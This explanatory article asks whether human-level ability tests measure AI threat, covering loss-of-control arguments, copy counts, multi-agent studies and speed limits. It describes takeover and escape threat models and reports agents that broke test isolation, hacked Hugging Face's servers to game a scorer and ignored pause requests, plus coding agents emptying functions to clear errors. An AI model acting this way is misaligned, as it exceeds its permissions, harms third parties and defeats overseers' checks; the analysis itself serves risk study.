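# Tests of human-level general ability as a measure of AI threat: what a score can and cannot show about risk

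## What is the argument that links a human-level test to danger?

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) are meant to show how good a system is at some task. A few researchers want to use tests to judge whether a system is a threat. They propose measuring general ability, or whether the system thinks about as well as an ordinary person across many kinds of problem. A general-ability test is meant to measure this by comparing the system's results with people's on the same tasks. The standard for comparison is the "typical human", an ordinary adult, though each test defines this person differently.

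Billions of people have human-level general ability and very few of them endanger the world, so it needs explaining why the same ability in a machine would be dangerous. In *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021), David Jilk proposed a test of this kind and opened with a short argument for why it matters. He starts from what he calls final control, which people have over a system as long as they can stop it from spreading and can reach its power switch. He thinks that while people keep final control, they can manage the risks as they do with steamrollers and accounting software. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows.

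1. No machine (as of 2021) has escaped final control or even looks capable of it. The human mind is therefore the only known example of the abilities that escape would take. Jilk calls it a "reference implementation", an engineer's term for a working model that others can copy.
2. The same abilities in a machine would come with advantages that people lack. Copying the system would be quick and would lose nothing. It could connect directly to sensors and other machines, which people have to work through eyes and hands. Better hardware would make it think faster.
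3. Such a system could probably come to sustain itself without people, and would then outsmart them. So a system at human level is likely to escape final control. This is the sufficiency claim.
4. A system that lacks one of the major human abilities has a blind spot that people do not share. People are clever and devious, and they will find the blind spot and use it to keep control.
5. So a system that has not broadly reached human level is unlikely to escape. This is the necessity claim.

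If both claims hold, a test for human-level ability can also signal a risk of loss of control. Jilk hopes that rising scores would give some advance warning, but he does not promise it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the premise about copying and speed. Jilk says explicitly that the machine need not be as creative as Einstein or da Vinci, and that it needs no body as long as it can move around the Internet. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remarks that a single person without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology. The human example therefore shows what many minds can do together over a long time, and the argument needs copies and speed to put something comparable within reach of one system.

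An earlier version of the necessity claim appears in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* (Jilk 2017), which asks what an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would require. In such an explosion, each AI system builds a more intelligent successor. Each system would have to work without human help and prevent people from interrupting the process. To do that, it would have to predict how people will attack it, and Jilk argues that it cannot do so without concepts that work much as human concepts do. People are "masters of the 'hack'", he writes, and will exploit any model of the world that is too rigid. He mentions the care the Allies took in the Second World War to hide that they had broken Germany's Enigma code. A machine that learned about people only by observing what they do could be deceived in the same way.

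That is a decent argument about intelligence explosions, but it doesn't fully support the necessity claim because it concerns only a system that must hold off human opposition through a long process of self-improvement. In the same paper, Jilk grants that a system without human-like concepts, let loose on the Internet, might in the most extreme case have effects that are "incidentally devastating but not existentially threatening". He also calls such concepts necessary but by no means sufficient, because the system would also need some drive to build successors. The 2021 sufficiency claim includes no similar condition about the system's drives. Jilk writes of the machine accomplishing "its ends" and assumes it has some.

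Jilk also leaves it to others to interpret the results, and by "cognition" he means only that a system perceives some input and produces certain kinds of output. He excludes systems that could escape control without resembling a human mind, and makes no claims about their risks. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with step 4, which seems to cover any system with a gap in its abilities, however strange the system is. In his summary, Jilk makes a narrower claim, that a system *designed* to have human-like cognition, and not yet at human level, is unlikely to escape. On that reading, a low score is reassuring only if someone has first shown that the system is an unfinished version of a human-like mind, and not a different kind of system that does badly on human questions.

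### An earlier proposal: a machine IQ

Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, had already tried to address the question of AI threat with a single number. They treated people and machines alike as systems with four abilities: taking in knowledge (I), putting it out (O), mastering and storing it (S), and creating new knowledge (C). A system's IQ, Q, is then a weighted sum of its results on the four:

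Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

They built 15 sub-tests on this scheme and in 2014 gave them to 50 search engines and to people of three ages. The 18-year-olds scored 97, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the six-year-olds 55.5, while Google, the highest-scoring search engine, reached 26.5. By 2016 Google had risen to 47.28, still below the six-year-olds, and Apple's assistant Siri scored 23.94. The paper describes two possible futures, one in which machine IQ overtakes slowly rising human IQ and one in which it keeps getting closer but never overtakes it. Repeating the test every year would show which was happening.

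The scores are of historical interest only, since they describe search engines and assistants of a decade ago. A more lasting problem is that Liu and colleagues don't explain why crossing the line would be dangerous. Jilk provides that explanation, but he uses a different meaning of "human level". Liu and colleagues use a weighted sum, in which great strength in storing knowledge can make up for having no creativity at all. Jilk's blind-spot argument depends on the weakest of the major abilities, so a machine could match an adult's total on the IQ scale and still, by his reasoning, be easy to control.

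### What a test measures and what a threat requires

A machine IQ test is a benchmark, a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks measure capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. A dangerous capability is, more narrowly, the ability to do, or to help someone do, a specific seriously harmful act, such as a large cyberattack.

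Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A locksmith can break into a stranger's house, but hardly any locksmiths do. When researchers call an AI system misaligned, they mean that it has a propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

A capability or propensity amounts to a threat only once someone can say how it leads to harm. A threat model describes the path from a system's abilities to a harm, including who acts, with what means and against what defences. "AI could attack hospitals" is only a worry, but it becomes a threat model once it specifies, say, a criminal gang using an AI model to find flaws in a particular kind of hospital software faster than the hospitals' technicians can repair them.

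Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. An AI system with access to cloud computing, for example, has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot does not, even if both run the same model. Jilk's argument is almost entirely about capability. Jilk does not discuss propensity, and addresses the environment only by assuming that the system can reach other machines.

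He at least tries to connect a score to a danger. Many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to the risk of losing control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

### Lost control and serious harm

"Threat" can mean at least two outcomes, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

Jilk is concerned with permanent loss of control, which he treats as all-or-nothing, in that people either hold the power switch or they do not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) finds the same view in the foundational literature on AI safety and contrasts it with later work that treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so broadly that a chatbot which gets round one of its restrictions technically counts. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's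 control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and the loss is permanent only where regaining control is impossible.

AI can cause serious harm even while people keep final control. A model that obeys every instruction can help a criminal do great damage, and a system can wreck something important before its operators switch it off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that permanent loss of control, in turn, will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, although it says most such scenarios would probably lead to bad outcomes. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

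Carlsmith's argument for worrying about AI treats such outcomes separately. It has six premises, and he assigns each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. One premise is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. A later one is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and the last is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A reader can therefore accept the premise about damage but reject the one about disempowerment. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises would hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

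Carlsmith's starting condition also differs from Jilk's. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at *some* tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them. These systems need not match the typical human in every area. A system could meet Carlsmith's condition and fail Jilk's test, or pass the test without meeting the condition.

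### The argument in numbers

A short formula shows how Jilk's two claims fit together. Let H stand for "the system has human-level general ability" and T for "it is a threat". Write P(T|H) for the probability that the system is a threat if it has human-level ability, and P(T|not H) for the probability that it is a threat if it does not. Then

P(T) = P(T|H)·P(H) + P(T|not H)·P(not H)

The sufficiency claim is that P(T|H) is high, and the necessity claim is that P(T|not H) is low. If these probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, the formula would reduce to P(T) = P(H), and a test of human-level ability would be a test of threat. Jilk makes a weaker claim, using the words "likely" and "unlikely".

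For an invented example short of the limit, suppose that P(H) is 0.1, P(T|H) is 0.8 and P(T|not H) is 0.05. The probability of a threat is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.125. If P(T|not H) is 0.4 instead and the other values stay the same, the probability of a threat is 0.08 + 0.36, or 0.44. That is more than three times as high, although P(H), the estimate of the system's general ability, has not changed.

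A general-ability test provides evidence only about P(H). A tester might also notice, for example, that the system is good at writing malicious software, but that would be evidence of a dangerous capability and would need its own argument. The table, again with invented inputs and with P(T|H) fixed at 0.8, shows how far test results could move the answer.

| P(H) after testing | P(T) if P(T\|not H) = 0.05 | P(T) if P(T\|not H) = 0.4 |
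|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0575 | 0.404 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.76 |

The test is useful in the middle column, where a very poor score cuts the estimated threat by more than half and a very good one multiplies it almost sixfold. In the right-hand column, a very poor score barely lowers the estimate, because most of the threat does not depend on general ability. However badly the system does, P(T) cannot fall below P(T|not H), which the test cannot measure. The test's value depends on the gap between P(T|H) and P(T|not H), and if the two were equal, the score would carry no information about danger.

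The two columns can describe the same system. If T means permanent loss of control, a low value for P(T|not H) is at least arguable, for the reasons Jilk gives. If T means serious harm, those reasons mostly no longer apply, because a harmful system need not outwit everyone who tries to stop it, and a person who misuses an AI model can make up for what the model lacks. A poor score could therefore lower the estimated risk of permanent loss of control while barely changing the estimated risk of serious harm.

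## What do many copies add to one ordinary mind?

Copying is the easiest to quantify of the advantages that Jilk says a machine has over a person. Training an AI model, the long computation that fixes how it will respond, takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just trained a model therefore has enough computers to run a great many copies of it at once.

### How many copies?

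Holden Karnofsky worked out a figure in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI from those of the human brain and other biological comparisons. In round numbers, training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing that went into training would also run

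10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

copies for a year, or some 320 million. Karnofsky writes of several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compares that to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and to more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He also treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could look for ways to run more copies on the same ones.

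The estimate changes in proportion to each input. If one copy needs 10^16 operations per second, the same computing power runs only about 3 million copies. If developers instead reach human level with a thousandth of the training computation, the number falls to about 320,000, so easier training would mean fewer copies when human-level AI arrives. At a 2021 price of about a dollar per 10^17 operations, the training run in the example would have cost $10 trillion, around a tenth of the world's yearly output, although Karnofsky sets his example around 2036, when computing should be cheaper.

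Several hundred million extra workers would also need useful work. However many researchers there are, a new drug still has to go through trials and a new machine still needs parts and a factory. Rival governments might see one company's or country's monopoly on such a workforce as a threat and act before it got started. With these obstacles, the first year would probably be much messier than the arithmetic suggests. They only slightly weaken the claim that there would be many copies, since even a hundredfold cut leaves more than 3 million.

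A more serious difficulty for Jilk is that someone owns the computers. A developer can fill its own data centre with copies when training ends, but a system that escapes has to rent or steal machines elsewhere. The hundreds of millions of copies therefore matter to final control mainly if they turn against their owner while running on the owner's machines, where people can still cut the power. Karnofsky considers this objection and thinks a large population of copies would probably find servers out of people's reach, for example by recruiting human allies to rent them. He admits that such scenarios are speculative, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it.

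Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a smaller figure for a nearer date. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, which he says matches projected computing cluster sizes by about 2027.

People have knowingly run even fewer instances on related work. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of security experiments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. An agent is an instance that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Presumably many more instances are serving customers at any moment, but on unrelated jobs.

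### Copies of whom?

The arguments that cite large numbers of copies assume much more capable minds than Jilk's argument, which assumes only a typical human. Karnofsky calls his copies "merely human-level", but he gives them skills comparable to those of unusually well-paid people, including scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. He also says that the system can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. No single person can do all of that work, which includes programming, tax law and translation.

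Amodei imagines even more capable copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and asks the reader to picture 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world. A reader can agree that this would be an emergency, and that several hundred million hostile scientists and traders would be one too, without having a view on 50 million copies of an ordinary person.

Jilk's argument gets more support from the older idea of "collective superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system of many smaller minds whose overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. The members need not be brilliant, which is what Jilk wants. But Bostrom thought collectives do best on problems that can be split into parts, which members can work on in parallel and check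 separately. It is unclear how much of a takeover, or of any other serious harm, can be split this way.

A million copies of an ordinary adult could do some jobs that a small team of experts could not, such as telephoning every household in a country within a day or searching a forest for a lost child. But adding copies does not help with jobs that require knowledge or skill the original adult lacks. If that adult has never studied advanced mathematics, the copies will not prove a hard theorem by working in larger groups, because none of them can tell a promising first step from a useless one. A million different adults would do better, since they would include many nurses, electricians and programmers, and probably some mathematicians.

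The best reply on Jilk's behalf is that ordinary adults can learn. If one copy spent the equivalent of several years learning chemistry, the system could copy the trained version and have a million chemists, whereas human societies have to train every chemist separately. Amodei suggests something similar, that developers might train different groups of copies further for particular tasks. This advantage is probably the strongest reason to take the premise seriously for an ordinary mind. But the premise then depends on whether the original could learn a difficult trade over a long period without much help, because the danger now comes from copied specialists. A system might answer everyday questions as well as an adult does and still be unable to learn such a trade.

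### Trying again and again

Copies can also make up for a lack of skill by sheer repetition. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in k = 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In general, reaching 95% takes around 3/p attempts. A million copies making one attempt each are therefore likely to produce at least one success at a task that each copy would manage only once in 300,000 tries, which is a large gain for a mind of modest ability. If p is zero, the chance of success remains zero for any number of copies.

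Whether attempts are independent matters a great deal here. A system may succeed in 1% of its attempts because it has a small chance of success at every task, or because it does one task in a hundred perfectly and always fails the other 99. Repeating a task helps only if the system has some chance of succeeding at it. Each row of the table describes an invented system with the same 1% average.

| How the successes are spread | One attempt | 300 attempts |
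|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 95% |
| Half the tasks succeed 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 50% |
| One task in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One task in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

In the last row all copies fail for the same reason, and 300 of them are worth no more than one.

Someone also has to recognise the success. That is easy when the task is to open a lock, but hard when 300 copies have each proposed a design for a drug and only one design is good. A system that cannot tell which one is good has to test them all in a laboratory, so the number of laboratories limits how fast it can work. Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed. For example, a few hundred clumsy attempts to break into a company's network give its security staff plenty of warning.

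Repeated attempts achieve far more when copies can save their progress. If a task has 40 steps and a copy gets each one right half the time, one copy completes all 40 with probability 2^−40, about one in a trillion, so even a million copies working separately would almost certainly fail. If ten copies instead try each step and pass on the first result that works, they get past a given step with probability 1 − 2^−10 and past all 40 with probability 0.96, after at most 400 attempts at single steps. This example is optimistic, though, because it assumes that copies can always tell when a step has worked and that their failures are independent.

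### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Recent experiments suggest that copies of a model share many of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They then formed teams of up to 30 copies of the same model and averaged each team's estimates on a logarithmic scale.

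If the copies' errors had been independent and had pointed in no particular direction, a team of 30 would have cut the error of a single copy by 74–79%. The real teams cut it by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. Fortuna and Bertalanič express this as an effective number of independent estimates,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors across the questions. They measured a typical ρ of 0.906, which makes 30 copies worth about 1.1 independent estimates. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so by the same formula a million copies would also be worth about 1.1.

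Letting the copies debate did not help much. After three rounds, their answers were 93% closer together, but their shared error had barely changed. A copy that revised its answer alone gained at least as much accuracy as one that debated.

Using different models adds little independence. In the same data, the errors of two different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. If this pattern continues, teams of different models will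 not necessarily become more varied as the models improve.

People seem to differ from each other more than copies of a model do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading companies' models on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, 30 people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 4.4 independent estimates. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other studies, but it suggests that a crowd of ordinary people is a poor guide to what the same number of copies could do.

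*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a less formal example of copies acting alike. When 30 agents started a programming project together, 18 gave their first piece of work exactly the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and underlying models.

Averaging is a harsh test of copies because it needs their errors to cancel out. A search needs only one good answer and a way to pick it out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that picking it out is the hard part. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include a correct answer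 about 98.7% of the time.

### When do teams of agents beat one agent?

Averaging and voting only combine finished answers. Most serious projects require team members to divide the work, pass on results and build on what others have done, and the evidence is mixed on how well copies do this.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could follow up different sources at the same time, teams with a coordinator scored an average of 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, a gain of 80.8%. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst scored 0.170 compared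 with 0.568, a loss of 70%. A single agent could often make an object in three moves, while a team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, then use much of its computing budget on messages that the job hardly required.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That would support Jilk's premise, since it would mean copying helps mediocre minds most. But the rule looks fragile. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical effect behind it did not hold up under a stricter check by Kim, Gu and colleagues themselves.

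Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service, in about 7,950 simulated conversations. They published their plan beforehand and compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points in their main analysis. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Part of the loss may have come from a flaw in the setup, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools. Yang and Shi also tested only one team design, so the result is weak evidence about teams in general.

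A Stanford study reached a similar conclusion about other tasks. The Decoder reports that a single agent almost always matched or beat teams given the same amount of computing, although some teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text that the agents had to read.

Giving a team and a single agent equal computing is a fair test for a company choosing a product, but too strict for judging a threat. Someone with a data centre to spare may not care that 50 agents do only the work of ten, as long as they do more than one agent could. Yang and Shi lifted the limit on the team's computing in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. At best, the team matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

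Extra agents help more with some other kinds of work. In the August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. Using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the parts of the code where Anthropic had told the separate agents to look, and within those parts the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that more work finds more flaws, but weaker evidence that cooperation helps. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

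The same agents did badly when their work depended on one another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were all poor, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew supported the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running its other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Human groups often fail in the same way, making worse decisions than their members' combined knowledge would allow.

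One result from AI research is more favorable to teams. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem and shared their findings through a forum. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they closed 97% of a performance gap that two human researchers had reduced by 23% in a week. This was Anthropic's own demonstration, and it had no comparison with one agent working for the same 800 hours, so it can't show what using nine contributed. The agents were also doing specialist work, so the result is weak evidence about what a million typical adults could do.

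### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a far larger group of agents cooperated, though no one had planned it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible, and while looking for a way around these, agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service.

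METR, investigating with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and other agents divided these up further. Some recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it had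 run for a very long time. A lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, because it would not have been around afterwards to use the results.

The attack also resembled the 40-step example. When an agent found a way further into Hugging Face's systems, it posted the discovery, another agent confirmed it, and hundreds more continued from there. Copies working independently would each have had to make every discovery themselves. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI likewise writes that pooling work and computing let the agents go well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

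But METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied. OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way, including one that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

The agents also shared a mistake. They had found a universal method of producing the hidden data within four hours, according to Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the investigation. But from a published description of the test, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI's version did not check this, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a nonexistent obstacle without improving their test scores. Their inference was reasonable given what they had read, but more than a thousand agents in constant contact failed to correct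 it, much as debate failed to correct the shared errors in the Fermi experiment.

The main limitation of this case as evidence for Jilk's premise is that the agents were not ordinary minds. A highly capable research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Its agents found previously unknown security flaws and combined them to get into well-defended systems, which very few people can do. Individual agents made a small number of key discoveries, and the hundreds of agents that followed used them.

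The incident is therefore good evidence that many copies of a specialist can achieve more than a single copy can, even when much of their effort is wasted. A fair test of Jilk's premise would need several hundred agents, each no better at breaking into computers than a typical adult. If none of them could find the first flaw, they would have nothing to build on.

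## What does higher speed add?

Extra copies help most when a job can be divided, but in many jobs each step depends on the one before. In a break-in, for example, no copy can start the fortieth step until the thirty-ninth is finished. A mind that thinks faster finishes each step sooner, whether or not the job can be divided.

Bostrom calls a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a person's brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (quoted in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*).

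This idea suits Jilk's argument because it assumes no more ability than a person has. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The one exception it gives is that members of a group often know different things and approach problems differently. Copies of one model mostly lack that variety, so a group of them would gain little advantage over a single fast mind from it.

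Higher speed mostly gives an ordinary mind more time to study. It doesn't let that mind solve a problem it couldn't solve with unlimited time. The extra study time matters because the case for copying ordinary minds depends on their learning difficult trades. At 100 times human speed, four years of study would take about 15 days. If a fifth of the training had to take place in a laboratory at the normal pace, it would take about ten months.

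### Thinking is only part of the work

Jilk expects a machine to gain speed from better hardware and from direct connections to other machines. Amodei estimates that powerful AI could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the response time of the physical world, or of the software it works with, may limit it. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, yet he imagines it taking only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. These are rough guesses, and the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

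An example Bostrom uses to show how fast an emulation could think also illustrates the physical limit. To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. The emulation could order a replacement before the cup landed, but delivery would still take the usual time.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, explains the reason for it in the original case, where engineers add processors to a computer. A calculation cannot finish sooner than its longest chain of dependent steps allows. The same arithmetic works for faster thinking. If f is the share of a job's time that goes on thinking, and s is the factor by which thinking gets faster, then

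speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that a person needs 100 hours to find a flaw in a program, 95 for thinking and five for waiting while programs run. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the 95 hours to 0.95, so the whole job takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster. With the same increase in thinking speed, a 100-day laboratory project with 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for cells to grow still takes 50.5 days, which is only about twice as fast. Waiting for people, such as an official who must sign off on a plan or a supplier who must make a delivery, limits the speed-up in the same way.

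| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

However fast the thinking gets, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2 in the first row and 20 in the second. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide in the series, reports much the same argument from the writer Kevin Kelly: faster thought would not speed up progress all that much, because slower processes would soon limit it.

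The objection is strong for laboratory work and weak for work on computers. It also depends on the slow part of the work being fixed, which it often isn't. Direct connections, Jilk's other advantage, remove the time spent typing and reading. A fast mind could also use its extra thinking time to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Neither makes cells grow faster, and Sandberg points out that large machines respond slowly to a fast controller, however good it is.

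### When a small speed-up is enough

When judging a threat, the size of a speed-up often matters less than whether the attacker or the defender finishes first. Suppose intruders need ten days inside a company's network to do serious damage, and the company's staff need three days to find them and shut them out. If the intruders spend half their time thinking, making that thinking 100 times faster cuts the ten days to about five, and the staff still stop them in time. If they spend 95% of their time thinking, the same speed-up lets them finish in about 14 hours, long before the staff can shut them out. Defenders can use fast AI too, so testing only the attacking system cannot show who would finish first.

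The same comparison applies to final control. If a supervisor checks a system every eight hours, and the system thinks 100 times faster than a person, it can do as much thinking between checks as a person does in 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Sandberg calls such differences in speed between a process and its controllers "cybernetic gaps". An automatic monitor could react quickly enough, but people's control would depend on the monitor detecting the right things.

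Speed also has disadvantages for the system. Sandberg notes that fast decisions may be based on little data, and a system that acts before it has the evidence can make a mistake that exposes it.

### Measured speed-ups in software work

Programming is a good place to look for real effects of higher speed, because most of the work happens on computers. In a striking case from 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, his widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which makes the project about 33 times faster in calendar time.

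That year is only an estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Still, the result seems to have been usable. Sumner says Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of that version in his own installation.

The figure of 33 also reflects both the speed of each copy and the number of copies, because Sumner ran up to 64 at once. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per copy, counting those that were reviewing. A single copy would presumably have taken far longer than 11 days.

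The project's hourly record illustrates Amdahl's law. It lists almost 800,000 lines added on the first day, none of which worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing stage at about two days. Most of the other nine days went to fixing about 16,000 compilation errors, and then to fixing failed tests. That time included waiting as well as more work by the model. Some tests took over a minute each, a slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times. Even if the first draft had appeared instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days.

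The copies also had unusually good guidance. They had a working program to imitate and a test suite with a million checks to reveal their mistakes. Sumner watched the process on most days and changed the instructions when it went wrong, for example when copies got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty ones. So the case is good evidence that a large job can take days instead of months when it runs entirely on computers and success is easy to recognise. Some harmful jobs are like this, such as adapting existing malicious software to a new system. But the case can't show how a mind with ordinary programming ability would do at any speed, because most adults could not translate Bun even if they had a century to do it.

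Gains in everyday work are much smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally check before they become part of a program. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After adjusting for monthly changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They treat this as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

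The change in how code was checked is more relevant to judging danger. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers. It mostly let people check less, rather than letting the review queue grow as Amdahl's law would suggest. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

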